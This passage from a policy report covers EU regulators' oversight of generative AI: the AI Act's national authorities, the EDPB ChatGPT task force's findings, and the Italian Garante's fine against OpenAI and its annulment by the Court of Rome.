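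The Act also provides for one contact point per country instead of one per AI system. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list included only eight of the 27 contact points in March 2026, seven months after the deadline. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, put the number of authorities on the Commission's initial list at about 2,000. That number probably includes many inspectors who deal mainly with other products, but the system is still much more complicated than the one the regulators had in mind.

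### Which countries chose data protection authorities

The AI Act requires member states to appoint two kinds of authority, one to supervise the market and one to approve the bodies that carry out outside assessments. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the appointments, nine member states had appointed both kinds by 17 June 2026, twelve had done so in part, and six had appointed neither.

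None of the nine made its data protection authority the single point of contact. Denmark and Malta included theirs among several market surveillance authorities but gave the coordinating role to a digital agency. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, while Cyprus and Lithuania chose communications regulators. Finland divided the work among existing authorities, including those for energy and medicines.

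Draft laws in three other countries gave privacy regulators a role. Luxembourg came closest to the joint opinion by proposing its data protection authority as both the main market surveillance authority and the contact point. In the Dutch draft, the data protection authority and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure coordinated supervision together. Slovakia proposed giving its privacy regulator a role only in particular sectors. Germany instead planned to appoint the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy.

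Most governments thus preferred regulators that deal with products, communications or digital policy, though not necessarily because they thought the GDPR had been poorly enforced. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* attributes the delays to disputes over the division of powers, slow legislation and national politics, and similar pressures may have affected the choice of authority.

### What the digital omnibus changes

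In November 2025 the Commission proposed two sets of amendments, together called the digital omnibus. The European Parliament approved the one on AI on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It delays the main duties for high-risk systems, with the longest delay for AI in regulated products, where the duties now start in August 2028. The text of the law lists the late appointment of national authorities among the reasons for the delay, so governments that missed their own deadline for appointing them helped give companies more time.

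The omnibus also moves some supervision to the Commission's AI Office. Only the AI Office can enforce the AI Act against a system built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both, or against AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and AI in regulated products. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

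ChatGPT is an example, since OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model behind it. A national authority that suspects a breach of the AI Act can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the office has four months to say whether it will. Supervision by the AI Office avoids another Irish bottleneck, but it gives the Commission the kind of dominant role that the EDPB and the EDPS opposed in 2021. Data protection authorities still enforce the GDPR against the same companies.

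Article 77 has also changed. Bodies that protect fundamental rights used to have a right to documents about high-risk uses and only had to inform the market surveillance authority of their request. They must now ask that authority for the documents, as the two versions in Future of Life Institute's *Article 77* show. The authority must cooperate and, if necessary, get missing information from the company. The new wording also covers more than high-risk systems. A data protection authority can still use its GDPR powers to question a company directly, so the extra step matters more for bodies without such powers.

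The second set of amendments would change the GDPR itself. Information would no longer count as personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person concerned, and developing or operating AI could count as a legitimate interest. Both changes could limit what privacy regulators can do about AI, whatever role they have under the AI Act. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that this proposal was still going through the legislative process in July 2026. The Austrian authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), had predicted in a newsletter that negotiations would take at least two to three years.

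### Austria

Jelinek's former authority shows what the 2021 design would have demanded of a small regulator. In spring 2026 Schmidl reported that Austria was late in implementing the AI Act and had not yet named its market surveillance authorities. His authority had been on the list of fundamental rights bodies since 2024. He expected it to become a market surveillance authority at least for the systems covered by Article 74(8), and parliament could add others.

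The Datenschutzbehörde had little capacity for this. Its *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026) gives its budget as €6.1 million in 2025 and €5.9 million in 2026, with the equivalent of 51 full-time posts. Complaints were rising, and since July 2025 the authority had been unable to replace most of the roughly 20 administrative trainees it had that year. New laws on political advertising and platform work were also adding to its duties. Schmidl warned that it could not enforce the AI Act at all without more staff, and said it needed technical specialists.

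The authority had already cut back its existing work. It now opens investigations on its own initiative only when it has a concrete suspicion of a serious violation, and it sends staff to the European Board's expert subgroups only when a topic affects its essential interests. Those subgroups draft the Board's guidelines and opinions, so the authority's tight budget also reduces Austria's part in the European cooperation that Jelinek spent five years promoting.

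In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute still described Austria's plans as unclear. A 2023 government programme had indicated that the AI Service Desk at the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator would eventually become a market surveillance authority.

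## The ChatGPT task force and what became of it

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed subscribers' payment information. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of the breach from the press, according to the Court of Rome (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). On 30 March the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy.

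The breach prompted the order. The Garante also questioned whether OpenAI had told people it was collecting their data, and whether it had any legal basis for using that data to train a model, as IAPP (2023) reported. Another objection was that OpenAI did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy.

On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met certain conditions. QuiFinanza's *ChatGpt, le condizioni del Garante della Privacy* (2023) lists five. OpenAI had to publish a privacy notice, base training on consent or legitimate interest instead of its contract with users, let people object to the use of their data, introduce age checks and, by 15 May, run an information campaign in the Italian media. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection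 Authority fine*.

### Why the Board set up a task force

The Board discussed ChatGPT on 13 April, at Spain's request, and decided to set up a task force. Spain announced its own preliminary investigation the same day, and Germany's data protection commissioner had said Germany could follow Italy's example. France received at least five complaints. In Poland the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained that ChatGPT had invented details of his biography.

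All these authorities could act at once and might reach conflicting decisions, because OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU and so no lead authority. They needed a way to coordinate.

The task force let the authorities share information and agree on a common questionnaire, which several of them sent to OpenAI. The questions covered the legal basis for processing, security, how long OpenAI kept data and how people could exercise their rights, according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*. Only the individual authorities could ban ChatGPT or fine OpenAI. An unnamed source at one authority told Reuters that the members wanted general policies and were not seeking to punish OpenAI (Inquirer Business, *European privacy watchdog creates ChatGPT task force*, 2023).

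Jelinek chaired the Board when it made this decision but left the chair six weeks later, so nearly all of the task force's work happened under Anu Talus. Jelinek discussed ChatGPT in her farewell podcast with Euractiv, and the podcast's description presents ChatGPT as an example of the "disruptive" AI that challenges data protection. The description does not include her answers, so it does not show whether she supported or opposed Italy's ban.

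The Board did not specify the task force's mandate until 16 January 2024, nine months after the launch. The members were to exchange information, coordinate what they told the public, and "swiftly" list the issues that needed a common approach. On 15 February, the Irish Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's EU establishment and became its lead authority. The main reason for having a task force then applied only to what OpenAI had done before that date.

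### The report of May 2024

The task force published its findings in the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). The findings covered the period from ChatGPT's release to February 2024, and the task force called them "preliminary views" because national investigations were still under way.

The members divided OpenAI's use of personal data into five stages: collecting training data, preparing it, training the model, handling prompts and answers, and using prompts for further training. A legal basis that works at one stage may fail at another. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT knows that OpenAI will receive it, but someone named on a web page usually doesn't know that OpenAI has copied the page.

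OpenAI relied on legitimate interest for scraping the web. Besides weighing its interest against people's rights, a company that uses this basis has to show that the interest is lawful and that the processing is necessary for it. Safeguards can tip the balance in the company's favour. According to William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a law firm's summary, the task force suggested four kinds:

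- precise criteria for what to collect
- leaving out certain categories of data
- leaving out certain sources, such as public social media profiles
- deleting or anonymising personal data from scraped pages before training

OpenAI has to prove that its measures work. The task force accepted that nobody can examine every item in such a large dataset, but it did not excuse OpenAI from complying with the law. For sensitive data, legitimate interest is not enough. If a scraped forum post reveals that a named person has cancer, OpenAI also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR. *The Data Brief*, published by the barristers' chambers 5 Essex Chambers, mentioned automated filters as one way to keep such data out.

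On fairness, the task force said that OpenAI could not shift its legal responsibility to users. A clause in the terms and conditions making users responsible for what they type would not protect the company if someone entered a colleague's medical history.

The members dealt with transparency more briefly. A company that scrapes the web may be exempt from notifying people individually if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The exemption doesn't apply to prompts, because OpenAI is in direct contact with the people who write them and can tell them that it will use their text for training.

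Accuracy was a harder problem because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, while a language model generates probable text and can invent facts about real people. The task force wanted OpenAI to warn users that answers may be "biased or made up". Its report's clearest criticism of ChatGPT was that such warnings, though useful, were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" (Silicon Republic, *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*, 2024).

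The same problem affects the right to have false data corrected. OpenAI suggested that people ask for erasure instead when it could not correct an answer for technical reasons. GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* inferred that people could stop ChatGPT from repeating a falsehood about them but could not get it to state the truth. A month before the report came out, noyb had complained in Austria about ChatGPT's inaccuracy.

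The members did not decide whether OpenAI's scraping had been lawful. *EU ChatGPT Taskforce* quotes the privacy researcher Luiza Jarovsky, who argued that the Board should either hold OpenAI to the ordinary test for legitimate interest or explain why AI companies deserve a different one. The task force had no power to rule on OpenAI's conduct, but it could have set out a common view of the law. After thirteen months, it had mostly described the test that OpenAI would have to pass. GRIP also mentioned reports that national authorities had been waiting for the task force before deciding their own cases. If so, cooperation may have delayed those decisions.

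### Opinion 28/2024 on AI models

In December 2024, the Board gave a fuller answer in Opinion 28/2024, which applies to AI models in general. The Irish authority had requested the opinion after Meta announced plans to train its models on Facebook and Instagram posts.

One part deals with whether a trained model still contains personal data. The Board said that nobody may presume a model to be anonymous, although developers could argue that it stores only numbers and that the GDPR therefore stops applying once training is over. DLA Piper (2026) explained that the authorities must judge each case by the model's characteristics, how people can access it and the current techniques for extracting data from it. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of identifying someone from the training data has to be insignificant. A developer will struggle to meet that standard if users can get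 the model to reproduce a private person's address.

The Board also accepted that legitimate interest can justify training and using AI models. The law firm WSGR's announcement that regulators had confirmed it as "a valid legal basis" is right in general, but each company still has to pass the three-step test, and the Board did not say whether OpenAI had. The opinion settled part of Jarovsky's question by keeping the ordinary test for AI companies.

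### The Italian fine

Italy was the only country to complete its case. The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024, less than three weeks before Ireland became the lead authority. The Garante adopted its decision on 2 November and published it on 20 December, two days after the Board published Opinion 28/2024. Chiara (2025) discusses the decision and the opinion together.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. The court's judgment lists five findings:

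- OpenAI had not reported the breach of March 2023 to the Garante.
- It had not proved that it identified a legal basis for training before it started.
- Its privacy policy was inadequate.
- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It had not carried out the information campaign ordered in April 2023.

On training, the Garante faulted OpenAI only for not having settled on a legal basis in time. Whether legitimate interest could have justified the training is a separate question, so the Board's opinion did not undermine the Italian decision.

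OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision. The judge, Damiana Colla, considered only the first ground, that the Garante lacked competence to decide the case, and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

### Why the Garante lost

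The judge relied on Opinion 8/2019, which the Board adopted on 9 July 2019, while Jelinek was chair. The French and Swedish authorities had asked what happens to a case when a company moves its main establishment or creates one during the proceedings. The GDPR does not cover this explicitly. The Board answered that the lead authority can change until an authority adopts a final decision. If a company from outside Europe opens its first EU establishment while a national case is pending, that case goes to the new lead authority, which continues it in cooperation with the others.

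OpenAI's circumstances fit this description. The Garante had opened its case lawfully in January 2024 but had not reached a decision when Ireland recognised OpenAI's establishment in February. On the court's reading, the Garante should then have sent the file to the Irish regulator.

The Garante argued that the rule did not cover infringements that were already over. Its best example is the unreported breach, because the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for notifying the authority passed on 23 March 2023, one day before OpenAI incorporated its Irish company. The Garante said that competence over a completed infringement depended on the law in force when it happened. It therefore kept the completed infringements and sent Ireland its files on those it considered ongoing. It also cited paragraph 16 of Opinion 8/2019, which says the questions in the opinion arise "mainly" for continuing infringements.

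The court rejected this for several reasons. It took "mainly" to mean that an establishment is more likely to change during a long infringement, not that the rule excludes completed ones. It also thought that a court should be able to determine which authority is competent before examining the merits. Under the Garante's approach, a judge would first have to decide whether each infringement had ended, and two authorities could end up with parts of the same case. On the argument about the law in force at the time, the court replied that the law was the same and only the facts had changed, since OpenAI now had an establishment. Other authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland, which the court took as confirmation.

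None of the exceptions applied to the Garante's fine, because the case did not concern Italy alone, the fine was not an urgent provisional measure, and Ireland had not declined to take the case.

The court's reading fits the wording of the opinion, but the Garante's was reasonable too. In a footnote to its 2024 report, the Board's task force had said that pending cases "should be transferred" when they concerned infringements of a "continuing or continuous nature". The Garante could naturally have concluded from this that it was allowed to keep other pending cases.

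Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, made the stronger objection that the court took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If Ireland cannot punish it, no authority can. They gave the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that has no EU establishment and that about a dozen European authorities are investigating. If DeepSeek obtained recognition for an EU establishment a month before the first fine, then under the court's reasoning all the pending national cases would collapse.

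The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), was less worried and expected the Irish authority to take up the allegations. Opinion 8/2019 gives this view some support, because there would be little point in transferring a pending case to an authority that could not decide it. One purpose of the opinion was to prevent cases where no authority considers itself responsible. But the opinion does not bind courts, and OpenAI could also contest Ireland's competence over the launch period. Christakis and Monga suggested referring the question to the Court of Justice of the EU.

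### After the judgment

In June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. By early December there had been no public report of an appeal.

In July the Court of Cassation did strengthen the Garante's position on another matter. The Garante had fined a book publisher €2,000, and the publisher argued that it had lost the power to do so by exceeding the one-year limit for deciding a complaint. The court disagreed (Corte di Cassazione, 2026). According to imgpress' *La Cassazione rafforza i poteri del Garante privacy* (2026), this and two related rulings mean that the Garante must notify a company of the alleged infringements within 120 days of definitively establishing them, but then has no separate deadline for its final decision.

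These rulings would not save the OpenAI fine, because they concern how long the Garante may take. The Court of Rome decided which country's authority may act, and none of OpenAI's ten grounds was about time limits. The rulings do leave in place a five-year limitation period that runs from the infringement. For ChatGPT's first weeks, that period would end in late 2027 unless a procedural step has interrupted it.

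The Irish authority has received the other regulators' files but has announced no decision on ChatGPT's launch. It has been more active against other AI companies. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its AI training plans. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object and technical measures to remove identifying details. In August 2024 the authority went to the Irish High Court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on Europeans' public posts, and X agreed the next month to stop permanently.

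### What the pressure achieved

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summed up the record as "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". As of March 2026, no authority besides the Garante had published a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT. The article's author recalled that shortly after the Italian fine, a representative of another authority said its own decision was ready and would appear soon, but it never did. In May 2026, by contrast, Canadian regulators published a joint report of more than 120 pages on OpenAI's compliance with privacy law (OIPC, *Joint Investigation Report PIPA2026 IR 01*, 2026).

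The same author credited regulators with changing the product. Within weeks of the Italian ban, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check. It later appointed a data protection officer and published a privacy policy for Europe. The early changes are the best evidence that enforcement worked, because OpenAI made them to meet the Garante's conditions for reopening the service in Italy. They resulted from one national authority's emergency order, before the task force had done any substantial work.

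The case that regulators caused the later changes is weaker. The author thought that pressure from regulators had helped persuade OpenAI to set up in Europe, but the company incorporated its Irish subsidiary six days before Italy's ban and three weeks before the Board created the task force. With millions of European users, OpenAI also had commercial reasons to open an office there. And it did not meet every condition, according to the Garante, which later fined it partly for not running the information campaign.

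The Garante has continued to act against other chatbots. It has kept DeepSeek banned in Italy, and it fined the maker of Character.AI €158,000, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*. But other developers cannot tell from OpenAI's concessions whether its original scraping was legal. The task force left that question to the national authorities, and the only court to receive a case about it did not rule on the merits.
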